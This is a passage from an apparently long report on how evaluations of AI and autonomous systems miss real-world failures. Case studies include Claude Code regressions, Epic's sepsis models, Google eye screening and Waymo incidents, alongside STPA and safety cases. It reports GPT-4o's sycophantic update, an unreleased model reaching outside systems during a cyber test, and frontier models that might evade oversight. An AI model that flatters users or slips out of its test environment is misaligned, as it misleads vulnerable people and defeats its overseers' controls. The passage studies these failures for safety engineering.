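Similar complaints followed in 2026, this time about the software around the model. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces them to three changes made in March and April. Developers who called the models directly through Anthropic's API were unaffected.

On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium because the model sometimes thought for so long at high effort that the program appeared frozen. Internal tests had found that medium effort gave slightly worse results and was much faster on most tasks. Users complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent, and the company reversed the change on 7 April. The tests had correctly detected the loss of quality, but Anthropic misjudged how much users would mind. The failure was therefore a poor trade-off rather than an integration hazard.

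A change on 26 March was meant to save money by deleting the model's older reasoning once when someone returned to a session after more than an hour. The software was then supposed to keep the full record again. Because of a bug, it deleted reasoning at every later turn, so the model had less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices. The model repeated itself and used tools oddly.

This bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test, and use by Anthropic's staff. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle for an hour, so a test that ran without pausing would never trigger it. Two unrelated experiments also made it harder to reproduce, one by suppressing it in most sessions. It was fixed on 10 April.

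On 16 April, Anthropic added an instruction to its system prompt that limited the text between tool calls to 25 words and most final answers to 100 words. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no decline. After complaints, engineers removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop for two models. The company withdrew the instruction on 20 April. The instruction had caused harm in combination with other changes to the prompt, so testing it alone might have missed the problem.

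A drop that small is hard to detect. An evaluator who wants an 80% chance of detecting a fall in success rate from 80% to 77% needs about 2,900 independent attempts with each version of the prompt. Testing both versions on the same tasks reduces that number, but a company that changes its prompt often would still spend a lot on testing.

Outsiders supplied much of the evidence. InfoQ (2026) describes Stella Laurenzo's independent audit of 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls. She found that the agent had shifted from researching a problem first towards editing files sooner. Anthropic's account describes similar symptoms but does not confirm all her claims. InfoQ also notes that Anthropic's staff had been using different builds of the program from the public. Their use was otherwise realistic, but it tested a slightly different product. The company has since promised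 that more of its staff will use the exact public version.

### The flattering GPT-4o update

OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, days after releasing it in April 2025. The update had made the model sycophantic, or too eager to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so even an uncommon effect could have reached many vulnerable people.

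The update generally looked good in offline tests, which run without live users. In A/B tests, where some users receive the new version and others keep the old one, the small group with the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy. The company had to choose between the testers' impressions and the favourable test results, and it released the update.

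OpenAI traces the behaviour to a combination of training changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that together these changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so training on their ratings probably strengthened the effect.

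This failure was a gap in OpenAI's testing rather than an integration hazard. The undesirable tendency was in the retrained model, so a suitable test could have detected it without ChatGPT's servers or real users, for example by presenting a bad plan and checking whether the model praised it. This is open to some disagreement, because ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations made the effects worse in some cases, and OpenAI admits that it had not focused on how many people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. The memory feature and the way people used ChatGPT affected how much harm the behaviour could do, but they did not cause the behaviour.

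The A/B test shows that realistic conditions are not enough to make a test reliable. It used the actual product and real users, as an operational test would, and its result was still wrong. One of its measures was the same kind of thumbs-up rating that OpenAI had added to the training. A model trained partly to win approval would be expected to score well on that measure, whether or not its advice was good.

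OpenAI noticed the problem within two days of completing the release, adjusted the model's instructions on Sunday night, and began fully rolling back to the previous version on Monday 28 April. The rollback took only about 24 hours because OpenAI controlled every copy of the product. The company now says that problems such as deception and unreliability can block a release even when A/B test results look good.

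### A sepsis warning that came too late

Hospitals encountered mismatches between evaluation and use well before ChatGPT. In 2018 the health-records company Epic Systems released a model to predict sepsis, a severe reaction to infection that can cause organ failure. The model calculates a risk score for each patient every 15 minutes, and hospitals can set it to alert staff when the score passes a threshold. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

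Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model. The AUC is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so guessing gives 0.5. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles et al., 2021) reports that University of Michigan researchers tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients, with sepsis in 7% of the stays, and found an AUC of only 0.63.

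University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains why Epic's accuracy figures were higher than the university's. Epic identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model evaluated this way gets credit for recognising what doctors already suspect. The researchers instead used a clinical definition and excluded scores produced after a clinician had acted, because a warning at that point has little value.

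The model also sent an alert for nearly one in five patients, and only 12% of those patients had sepsis during the rest of their stay. Even if staff responded only to each patient's first alert, they would have had to examine about eight patients to find one case. Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that the model still missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis.

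Epic disputed the study. One of the researchers, Karandeep Singh, agreed that Epic's analysis was not wrong by its own definition. But hospitals buy the model to detect sepsis before their doctors notice it, and Epic's evaluation did not measure whether it could. The main problem was therefore the choice of target, though differences between hospitals also mattered. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined three studies covering 922,754 cases and found an AUC of 0.65, with very large variation between sites. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that AUCs in earlier outside evaluations ranged from 0.47, no better than guessing, to 0.83, which matches Epic's best figure.

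### The updated sepsis model in 2026

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which addressed several criticisms of the first and can be fine-tuned on each hospital's own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems, using the scores it produced in live use. All four systems had fine-tuned the model before the test. To compare results across sites, the researchers found the threshold at each one that would catch 60% of sepsis cases.

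| Health system | AUC | Threshold (out of 100) | Flagged patients who had sepsis | Sepsis cases with no reliable early score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 10% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20% |

The new version outperformed the old one at every site, although its AUC at Michigan was slightly below the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had reported for it. The evidence is much more favourable than it was in 2021, but hospitals still can't copy each other's thresholds. If Michigan adopted Emory's threshold of 37, it would miss many patients whom a threshold of 14 would catch. Fine-tuning may account for some of this difference, since the sites no longer run exactly the same model.

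The last column shows how the model's performance depends on a hospital's routine. Epic advises against relying on scores from the first hour unless a blood count is available, and hospitals differ in how quickly they can take and process blood. The researchers excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis in that hour without a blood count. At Michigan, this left 70% of sepsis cases, and the model caught 60% of those, or about 42% of the total. A faster laboratory could raise the 42% without any change to the model.

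False alarms also remain common. Depending on the hospital, staff would have to respond to 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who develops sepsis within the next 12 hours. Suppressing repeat alerts for eight hours greatly reduces the number of alerts but doesn't make the remaining ones more accurate.

The model's influence on doctors makes these results harder to interpret. An alert may prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, which the study's definition of sepsis uses as evidence of a suspected infection. Some alerts could therefore be counted as correct partly because of the orders they prompted. Wong and colleagues found that sepsis rates stayed close to historical levels after the new model arrived, which suggests that this effect was small. They did not measure whether the model saved lives. As of August 2025, Epic reported that 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the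 new version, while more than 100 organisations still used the original.

### Eye screening in Thai clinics

Google's eye-screening system met a physical obstacle in real-life tests. Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness, so Thai nurses photograph patients' eyes and specialists elsewhere check the photos for damage. Confirming a diagnosis this way can take up to ten weeks. Google's system was designed to give a result in ten minutes and had been 90% accurate in the laboratory, according to Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests*.

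*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) is based on observing and interviewing nurses at eleven Thai clinics that were using the system. Developers had trained the model on high-quality scans and, as a sensible precaution, made it reject poor ones. But nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and the system rejected more than a fifth of the images, according to MIT Technology Review.

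A patient whose image the system rejected had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day. Nurses sometimes tried to retake or edit the photograph instead, and they were frustrated when the system rejected an image in which they saw no sign of disease. Clinics also had to upload the images for processing, and several had slow internet connections. One nurse said that patients had been waiting since 6 a.m. and that the clinic could screen only ten of them in the first two hours.

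If each patient had one photograph, a system that rejects a fifth of them and correctly reads about 90% of the rest would give a correct result to about 72% of patients. The laboratory figure leaves out the people who receive no result. This is an integration hazard because the model applied its image-quality rule and the nurses took photographs much as before, but many patients left without a diagnosis. Lowering the quality threshold would have produced more results and probably more errors, while better lighting would have helped without adding errors.

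Unlike the sepsis model's problems, this system's problems emerged during research intended to find them. Beede and colleagues worked alongside a study of the system's accuracy, before any widespread deployment, so their research is an example of a system-level test that worked. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, a later study of the technology in a Thai national screening programme, concluded that it could perform about as well as retina specialists. When the system flagged a patient, it was right 79% of the time, compared with 76% for the specialists who reviewed the images, a difference small enough to be chance. The early trouble in the clinics did not mean that the technology was unsuitable for Thailand, but this study, too, advises planners to consider local conditions and how clinics work.

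### Test environments as deployments

An evaluation can also cause harm if its test environment isn't isolated. An agent can use the environment's software, permissions and network connections to affect systems outside it. Evaluators may overlook this risk because a test isn't a deployment.

Suppose the bridge firm evaluates an agent that schedules repairs. Its engineers copy the repair database and tell the agent that everything is simulated, but one connection setting still points to the live database. The agent schedules 40 repairs correctly and scores 100%, and the next morning 40 crews set out to repair bridges that don't need repairs. The agent followed its instructions, and the database accepted valid orders. The engineers can't detect the mistake from the score, because it would have been 100% on the copy too.

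A readiness assessment of the test environment would list everything the agent can reach and confirm the list by experiment. The engineers could place a harmless marker in the copied database and check that the agent's software finds it. They could also give the agent a password that the live database rejects, so that a wrong setting would stop the test instead of sending out crews. Someone should watch the live systems and be able to halt the run. These precautions matter more as agents improve, because a more capable agent can do more through a connection nobody knew was open.

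### Who noticed the faults

Like the accident reports, these cases can't show how often systems fail, because outsiders rarely know how many changes went well. Companies also choose whether to publish an account, and Anthropic says it doesn't usually share this much technical detail about its infrastructure. Companies are more likely to explain faults that customers have already complained about, so faults that nobody noticed are missing. OpenAI does say that it made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. If the withdrawn update is one of the five, the failure rate is 20%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.5% to 72%. The sepsis studies have proper counts of patients, but they cover only one company's product, which researchers had reason to examine.

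The judgements in the last column below are hypothetical except where someone later ran the test. They also benefit from hindsight, as with the older accidents.

| Case | What was tested | What differed in use | Who noticed | Would a system-level test have caught it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude routing | Benchmarks, safety, spot checks and a small early release | Some requests went to the wrong servers | Users | Probably, with enough requests through the live router |
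| Claude output corruption | The same | Misconfigured TPU servers | Users reported worse answers, and Anthropic found the cause | Yes, with a check for out-of-place characters |
| Claude token selection | The same | A compiler bug appeared at certain batch sizes | Anthropic for one model, users for another | Perhaps, if the test reproduced the live batch sizes |
| Claude Code effort setting | Quality and speed at each setting | Users minded the loss of quality more than expected | Users | Only if it measured users' preferences |
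| Claude Code idle sessions | Code reviews, automated tests and staff use | Users returned after an hour | Users | Yes, if it included an hour's pause in the public version |
| Claude Code length limit | Several weeks of internal tests | The limit combined badly with other instructions | Users | Yes, and a broader evaluation later did |
| GPT-4o update | Offline tests, expert use and A/B tests | The main problem was an unmeasured trait of the model | Expert testers had doubts, and OpenAI confirmed the problem after release | Only with a measure of sycophancy, since the A/B test missed it |
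| Epic's first sepsis model | Agreement with billing codes and clinicians' actions | Hospitals needed a warning before clinicians acted | Outside researchers | Yes, if hospitals had compared early scores with clinical outcomes |
| Thai eye screening | Accuracy in the laboratory | Poor light, slow internet and busy nurses | Nurses and Google's researchers | Yes, and the clinic study did |

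## Hazard analysis and safety cases for a stated setting

Most of the faults that users, nurses and outside researchers found in deployed systems look easy to test for once someone has named them. Engineers use hazard analysis to try to name such faults before deployment. They work out how a system could cause harm, then write a safety case arguing that it is safe enough to release in a stated setting. These methods can reveal integration hazards that a capability test would miss, but they depend on how well the analysts understand the setting. Waymo put its driverless taxis through an unusually detailed version of this process, and the taxis still met hazards that the reviews had missed.

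### STPA on the bridge drone

Nancy Leveson developed system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) from her view that safety is a property of the whole system. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) divides the analysis into four steps.

Analysts first identify the losses they want to prevent, which are outcomes that people with a stake in the system would find unacceptable. A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss if outside conditions are bad enough. For the firm's 2 kg bridge-inspection drone, the losses might include an injury on the road below, damage to the bridge, and a crack that nobody repairs because the images were poor. One hazard is that the drone is closer to the bridge than its stopping distance. A gust is an outside condition rather than a hazard, because the firm can control how close the drone flies but not the wind.

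The next step is to draw the control structure, a diagram of which people and components give commands, what they control, and what feedback they receive. A controller chooses its commands using a process model, which is its current picture of the thing it controls, built partly from feedback (Thomas, 2024).

| Controller | Commands | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Operations manager | Assigns jobs and sets wind limits | Flight reports |
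| Inspector | Starts, aborts or takes over a flight | Pictures and alerts on a tablet |
| Vision and navigation model | Steers and brakes | Camera frames |
| Flight controller | Sets motor speeds | Gyroscope and accelerometer readings |

Analysts then take each command and ask when it would be unsafe. STPA distinguishes four ways a command can go wrong, shown here for the model's braking command:

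| Problem with the command | Unsafe example |
|---|---|
| Missing | The model does not brake as the drone approaches a pillar |
| Given when it shouldn't be | The model brakes to a hover in the path of a moving crane |
| Wrong time or order | The model brakes when less than 4 m remains |
| Wrong duration | The model stops braking while the drone is still moving forward |

The last step is to find scenarios that would lead to each unsafe command, or that would make a correct command fail. Several could make the drone brake too late:

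- The model overestimates the distance. It puts the pillar at 5 m when the true distance is 3.5 m, because the wider lens makes the pillar look smaller.
- The frames arrive late. At 3 m/s, an extra 0.2 seconds of image processing uses up 0.6 m of the drone's one-metre margin.
- The drone can't carry out the command in time. If a gust lengthens the stopping distance from 4 m to 5.5 m, braking at 5 m is too late.
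- The inspector sees the drone slow down, thinks it has stalled, and takes over before it has stopped.

Each scenario gives the engineers something to fix or test. To check for the lens problem, they only need to compare the model's distance estimates with tape measurements. They can find it without a crash and without suspecting the lens, because the analysis leads them to ask what could make a pillar seem farther away than it is. As with integration readiness levels, though, someone on the team still has to think of focal length as a possible cause.

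According to Thomas (2020), the causes STPA can help anticipate include flawed assumptions, missing requirements and interactions between systems. The last step, building scenarios, is the hardest to do consistently. Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, proposes a more formal procedure for it, partly because new practitioners may get stuck and partly to give reviewers a way to look for gaps.

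### Comparisons with older methods

In older methods such as failure modes and effects analysis, analysts usually start with a part and list the ways it could fail. The drone's lens could crack, fog up or come loose. A working lens with an unfamiliar focal length would not appear on that list, because nothing has failed.

Leveson and Thomas report that in comparisons with older methods, STPA found every cause the older methods found and many more, often ones that involved software or no failure at all. In some comparisons, the analysts did not know that the system had already had an accident, and only STPA identified its cause. These blind comparisons are better evidence than the longer lists of causes, which may include scenarios that will never happen. However, Leveson and Thomas are promoting their own method, and teams that volunteer to try a new method may be more thorough than teams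 using a familiar one.

STPA doesn't estimate probabilities either. The bridge firm can use it to learn that the lens and the wind could each cause late braking, but not which will cause it more often. The firm needs tests for that, and STPA helps it choose them.

### A small safety case

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, tie a safety case to deployment "in a given context". A fragment of one for the lighter drone might look like this:

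| Element | Content |
|---|---|
| Operating limits | Daylight, dry weather, wind up to 8 m/s, approach speed up to 3 m/s, the new camera with its present lens |
| Claim | Within these limits, the drone touches the bridge on fewer than 1 in 1,000 flights |
| Argument | Each flight has one approach, and contact occurs only if the drone brakes too late or needs more than 4 m to stop |
| Evidence on braking | 3,000 approaches, with every distance estimate within 5% of the truth |
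| Evidence on stopping | 300 stops in winds up to 8 m/s, all within 4 m |

A reviewer can now see that there are too few trials to support the claim. Three hundred clean stops give a 95% upper bound of about 1% on the failure rate, ten times the claimed rate. Even 3,000 clean trials of each kind would not be enough, because the bounds for braking and stopping would each be 0.1%, which together allow a contact rate of 0.2%. The firm would need about 6,000 clean trials of each kind. Otherwise, it would have to weaken the claim or add an independent safeguard such as a laser rangefinder.

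The argument also omits a scenario the STPA identified, in which the inspector takes over too early. More evidence on braking and stopping would not address this omission.

The operating limits are part of the claim. If the wind reaches 12 m/s, the safety case no longer supports the flight, although the drone might still be safe. The firm needs a way to keep the drone within its limits, such as software that prevents takeoff when a wind gauge reads above 8 m/s. Geographic limits are among the easier ones to enforce. According to *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020), Waymo's cars do not accept a starting point, destination or route outside their permitted area.

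Regulators don't always tie their safety criteria to such limits. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (2025) compares two regulations for automated vehicles that both use human driving as the baseline. The EU regulation ties its criteria to a system's operational design domain, the car industry's term for operating limits, but UN Regulation 157 does not. Without that link, a developer could compare a car that drives only on dry motorways with human drivers on all roads in all weather.

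### Parts developed without a known vehicle

The car industry separates hazards caused by malfunctions from those that arise when everything works as designed. ISO 26262 covers malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems, as *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) explains. A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers functions that are inadequate for the situation even though no part is broken. If the bridge drone were a car, its new lens would come under ISO 21448.

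ISO 26262 also has a rule for a "safety element out of context", a part that a supplier develops before knowing which vehicle will use it. The supplier of a brake controller, for example, must write down what it assumes about the vehicle's weight, sensors and power supply. The carmaker must check those assumptions when it installs the part. If one is false, the companies have to change the part or the vehicle, or show that the difference is harmless.

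This rule suits reused AI models well. The supplier of the bridge drone's vision model would state the focal length it assumes, and the firm would have to check the new camera against that figure before fitting it. The rule is a practical version of the assume-guarantee contract, and unwritten assumptions in a trained model weaken both.

UL 4600, a standard for driverless vehicles and other autonomous products, requires a safety case for the whole product, including matters such as maintenance and interactions with people as well as driving. It lists many topics that the developer must address, but doesn't prescribe one set of tests or a pass mark. The list makes it harder to forget a known hazard, but it can't include one that nobody has thought of.

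The University of York's AMLAS, short for Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems, concentrates on the trained component. It has six stages:

1. Identify the safety requirements that the system places on the component.
2. Turn them into requirements for the model. For the drone, "stop before contact" might become "estimate distances to pillars within 5% in images from this camera".
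3. Justify the choice of data.
4. Justify how developers trained the model.
5. Verify the model on separate data.
6. Integrate the model and check that it still meets the system's requirements.

A developer who measures only the model's score on new images has completed most of stage 5. Stage 6 would reveal the lens problem, provided the firm repeats that stage when it changes the camera.

### How Waymo approves a release

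Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company, Alphabet, uses twelve criteria to decide whether new driving software is ready for the road. Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025), in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, describe the criteria, which fall roughly into these groups:

| Subject | What reviewers examine |
|---|---|
| Design | Hazard analyses, cybersecurity, and tests of each requirement |
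| Collisions | Performance in staged conflicts, predicted crash rates compared with human drivers', encounters with pedestrians and cyclists, and rare situations that could cause severe injuries |
| Ordinary traffic | Compliance with road rules, and how often cars stop improperly, get stranded or delay others |
| Known problems | The worst plausible result of each bug, and progress on unresolved risks |
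| Live service | Monitoring for new hazards, with the power to suspend some or all of the service |

Waymo approves a particular configuration of hardware and software on a particular vehicle for a particular use, such as ride-hailing. This is much narrower than approving a model. Waymo says in *Safe to Deploy* (2025) that it repeats the same analysis before expanding to a new area, introducing a new vehicle platform or releasing a safety-relevant software update. It may add reviews for a new set of sensors or a new base vehicle.

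Favarò and colleagues explain that reviewers combine tests of the new configuration with still-relevant data from earlier ones. This saves a great deal of driving, but someone has to judge which older data still apply. The bridge firm faces the same difficulty with its old drone's test flights.

Waymo can also attach conditions to an approval, such as excluding dense fog, limiting the fleet's total mileage, or allowing fewer miles in a city whose rainfall it knows less about. The people responsible for each evaluation method write reports, a steering committee makes a recommendation, and a safety board decides. The board doesn't calculate one overall score, because Waymo considers it impossible at present to add up such different risks.

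The main weakness of Waymo's published account is that it omits the numerical targets. Favarò and colleagues argue that the industry and regulators must first agree on how to measure the remaining risk. Until Waymo publishes the targets, outsiders can see what it examines but can't tell whether a release passed easily or barely.

### Gathering evidence before full use

Developers have several ways to learn how a system will behave in real conditions without exposing everyone to it at once.

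In shadow use, the new system receives live inputs, but nobody carries out its commands. A pilot could fly the lighter bridge drone while the engineers log its model's braking commands. If the drone also carried a laser rangefinder, the engineers would soon see that the model overestimated distances by about 43%. They would not learn whether the drone can recover from the model's mistakes, because the pilot's decisions determine what the camera records next. They also would not see how inspectors react when the model controls the drone.

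A simulated deployment estimates what would have happened if the new system had been in control. Waymo combines actual collisions with simulated versions of collisions and near misses from its tests and earlier service, so it can estimate a crash rate for software that has driven few real miles. The estimate depends on how well the simulator predicts other road users' reactions, and on whether the recordings include the conditions that will matter, including rare ones such as a citywide power cut.

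In a staged release, a few customers or vehicles get the new system before the rest. Waymo introduces releases gradually across its fleet and within each city, with extra monitoring at the start. This limits the damage from a fault, but a small stage can miss a rare one. If a fault appears independently on one trip in 10,000, a stage of 5,000 trips has a 39% chance of revealing it, and a stage of 30,000 trips has a 95% chance. Even a long first stage can't reveal a problem that arises only when thousands of cars need help at the same time.

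### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and many Waymo cars stopped at junctions with their hazard lights flashing. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but requests came in so quickly that a backlog formed, and some cars waited in the road for an answer.

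Waymo had about 70 people available at any time to help its whole fleet, according to CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall*. The fleet had more than 2,500 cars at the time, or roughly 36 for each worker. Such a system can quickly become overloaded. In a hypothetical case where each answer takes 30 seconds, 70 workers can handle 140 requests a minute. If 200 arrive each minute, the backlog reaches 600 after ten minutes, and the next car waits more than four minutes.

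This is an integration hazard. It was cautious for an uncertain car to ask for help, and the remote workers could handle normal demand. Waymo says it introduced the confirmation requests early in its deployment and that they worked in smaller power cuts. The requests became dangerous when the fleet was large and many cars needed answers at once. Analysts might have found this through an STPA of the remote workers, by considering what happens if their answer comes too late.

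CBS News also reports that mobile service failed and cars lost contact with their base. Most pulled over, but city officials counted 63 reports of cars stopped in junctions. If those were the only failures, they would be less than 1% of encounters with dark signals. But one car was blocking a fire engine on its way to a fire, according to a text message from the mayor in Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026). City officials also had trouble reaching Waymo, and the company apologised for this.

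Experts disagreed about the remedy. The engineering professor Billy Riggs told CBS News that the cars could have pulled over without a mobile connection, and blamed regulators for requiring one. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wanted rules guaranteeing backup remote workers, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026). Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University argued that regulators should demand proof that the cars can handle an earthquake. More workers would shorten the queue for remote help but would not help cars that had lost their connection, so a fleet also needs a safe response that doesn't depend on reaching a remote worker.

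Waymo's criteria already covered stranded cars and delays to other traffic, and it held separate reviews of its readiness for operations and incidents. But the reviews evidently did not prevent the problems caused by this combination of fleet size, power cut and lost communications. Waymo responded by giving its cars more information about regional power cuts and revising its emergency procedures. In July 2026, the mayor asked for statewide standards after Waymo cars contributed to gridlock during the Fourth of July celebrations, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026).

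### School buses

US drivers must generally stay stopped while a school bus is loading children and flashing its red lights. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped for buses and then drove on too soon. Waymo's account is in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road safety regulator.

The cars had long used a feature that keeps them from obstructing priority vehicles, including buses. It caused no known problems of this kind until a software release dated 20 August changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as an obstruction, and the car drove past the bus. The feature's earlier safety record had depended on the previous prediction method.

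Waymo began using the release widely in mid-September, and the first known incident followed on 22 September, so the earlier, smaller stages had produced no known warning. Shadow use might have revealed the fault, because the new software would have commanded the car to move while the old software waited, but only if the trial included enough stopped buses.

Field monitoring found the first incident, which had not led to a citation. Waymo had corrected the software on all 3,067 affected vehicles by 17 November, eight weeks later. It linked 12 citations and no collisions to the fault.

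The correction did not end the violations. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a later incident. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a bus and sent a query to a remote worker in Michigan about whether it was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past. The board's account is preliminary, but it suggests a different cause from the one Waymo had corrected. Remote assistance failed in Austin because the answer was wrong, whereas in San Francisco it had failed because answers came too slowly.

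In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked. Most of the incidents it had identified happened after the correction, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The correction could still have reduced the rate of incidents. For example, if there had been four incidents a week in the eight weeks before it and one a week in the 40 school weeks after it, most incidents would have come after the correction (40 compared with 32), even though the rate had fallen by three quarters.

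Waymo maintains that it handles school buses better than human drivers do. In CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*, the company says its cars safely navigate thousands of school bus encounters each week. Five human drivers also passed the bus in the Austin incident. But comparing Waymo with human drivers requires the number of violations per encounter for both groups, which a count of Waymo's citations doesn't provide.

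### Operating limits a car can't recognise

A company can respond to a newly discovered hazard by narrowing the system's operating limits. Waymo found that its cars might slow down for a flooded lane on a faster road but not stop. It tightened its weather limits and updated its maps while it worked on a permanent correction (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, 2026).

This approach works only if the company or the car can detect when conditions, such as roadworks, are outside the limits. In April 2026, Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past signs closing a motorway ramp and entered planned roadworks. Waymo restricted motorway driving until it had improved its handling of closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the cars failed to recognise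 the roadworks, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both.

Waymo then restricted motorway driving again, updated the software and began to resume service on 25 June. KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026) reports that California ordered the company off the state's motorways on 17 November, after what Waymo called "recent freeway construction zone encounters". Excluding all motorways is cruder than excluding roadworks, but a car can comply by using a map.

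### Safety cases for frontier models

Developers of the most capable general-purpose models, or frontier models, have begun to adopt safety cases. These mostly start from dangerous capabilities, for example by arguing that a model can't help a novice attack critical infrastructure (an "inability argument"). *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the AI evaluation research organisation METR, counts twelve company policies for keeping the risks of frontier models acceptable.

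OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* defines its scope mainly by the model and the size of the possible harm, whereas Waymo's approval specifies a vehicle, a use, a set of cities and a maximum mileage. The framework applies to models that meet definitions in Californian and EU law, and it focuses on catastrophic and systemic risks. It covers models that OpenAI has released and, in some cases, models in internal use that might evade oversight.

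A model's surroundings still matter in this framework. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* says that OpenAI must revise its reports on a model if new integrations increase the risk. That requirement would cover a new connection that makes a cyberattack easier, but probably not a mismatch between a model and a hospital's records that harms one patient at a time, because that harm would not meet the framework's definition of catastrophic.

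Training and testing are settings too. OpenAI tightened network access and permissions in its research systems after an unreleased model reached outside systems during an internal cyber test, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). A safety case for such a test would need a claim about the test environment, such as that the model can't reach any system outside a stated list. The model's score on the cyber test would help show how strong the barriers must be, but it could not show that they work.

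A frontier developer can't inspect every business that uses its model, so it can't realistically write a safety case for each setting. The car industry's rule for parts designed without a known vehicle suggests a more practical way to divide the work. The developer could state what it assumes about a deployment, for instance that a person approves every payment or that the harness preserves the model's earlier reasoning. The business would then check those assumptions in its own system and write the part of the safety case that only it can support.

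### Confirmation bias and independent review

A team that writes a safety case usually wants to release the system, so it may look harder for evidence in favour than against, as Leveson and others have argued. The form of a safety case can encourage this bias, because the author starts with the claim that the system is safe and then looks for support. STPA instead starts by looking for ways the system could cause a loss. In the bridge firm's safety case, for example, everyone could focus on the evidence about braking and stopping and overlook the inspector who takes over too soon.

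The usual response to the risk of confirmation bias in a safety case is independent review. Favarò and colleagues acknowledge this risk and describe how Waymo tries to reduce it. Certified safety experts who did not develop or carry out the evaluation methods lead the writing of the safety case. The people responsible for those methods then check that the experts have described the methods correctly, and another independent reviewer looks for bias. Waymo also uses a "Case Credibility Assessment". *Expanding the Classical V-Model for the Development of Complex Systems Incorporating AI* (2025) describes it as a response to doubts about whether the claims, arguments and evidence are reasonable and trustworthy.

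This is better than letting a team approve its own work, but the final reviewer still works for Waymo. People in one company can share assumptions, such as how many cars will request help at once, and an interest in releasing the product. An outside reviewer is less likely to share either, but without Waymo's unpublished targets and test results, they could check only that the argument is well organised.

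## Readiness of operators and institutions in audits and surveys

Waymo's remote workers answered too slowly in San Francisco, and one answered wrongly in Austin, so both failures depended on people outside the car. A test of the model can't measure staffing, training or legal authority, which depend on the organisation that uses the system. Several groups have written scales for rating these, and US government auditors have asked agencies what they have in place. The answers mostly show whether a procedure exists, not whether it prevents harm.

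### Human readiness levels

Human readiness levels (HRLs) rate how well developers have fitted a system to the people who will use it, on a scale from 1 to 9 like the TRL scale. The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, a US professional body, published the scale in 2021 as the standard ANSI/HFES 400. An HRL doesn't rate the people themselves, but Browne and Bailey's human readiness gate covers their training and procedures. The table condenses the levels and applies them to the lighter bridge drone.

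| HRL | Condensed definition | Possible evidence for the drone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic principles of human behaviour observed | Studies of when people take over from automation |
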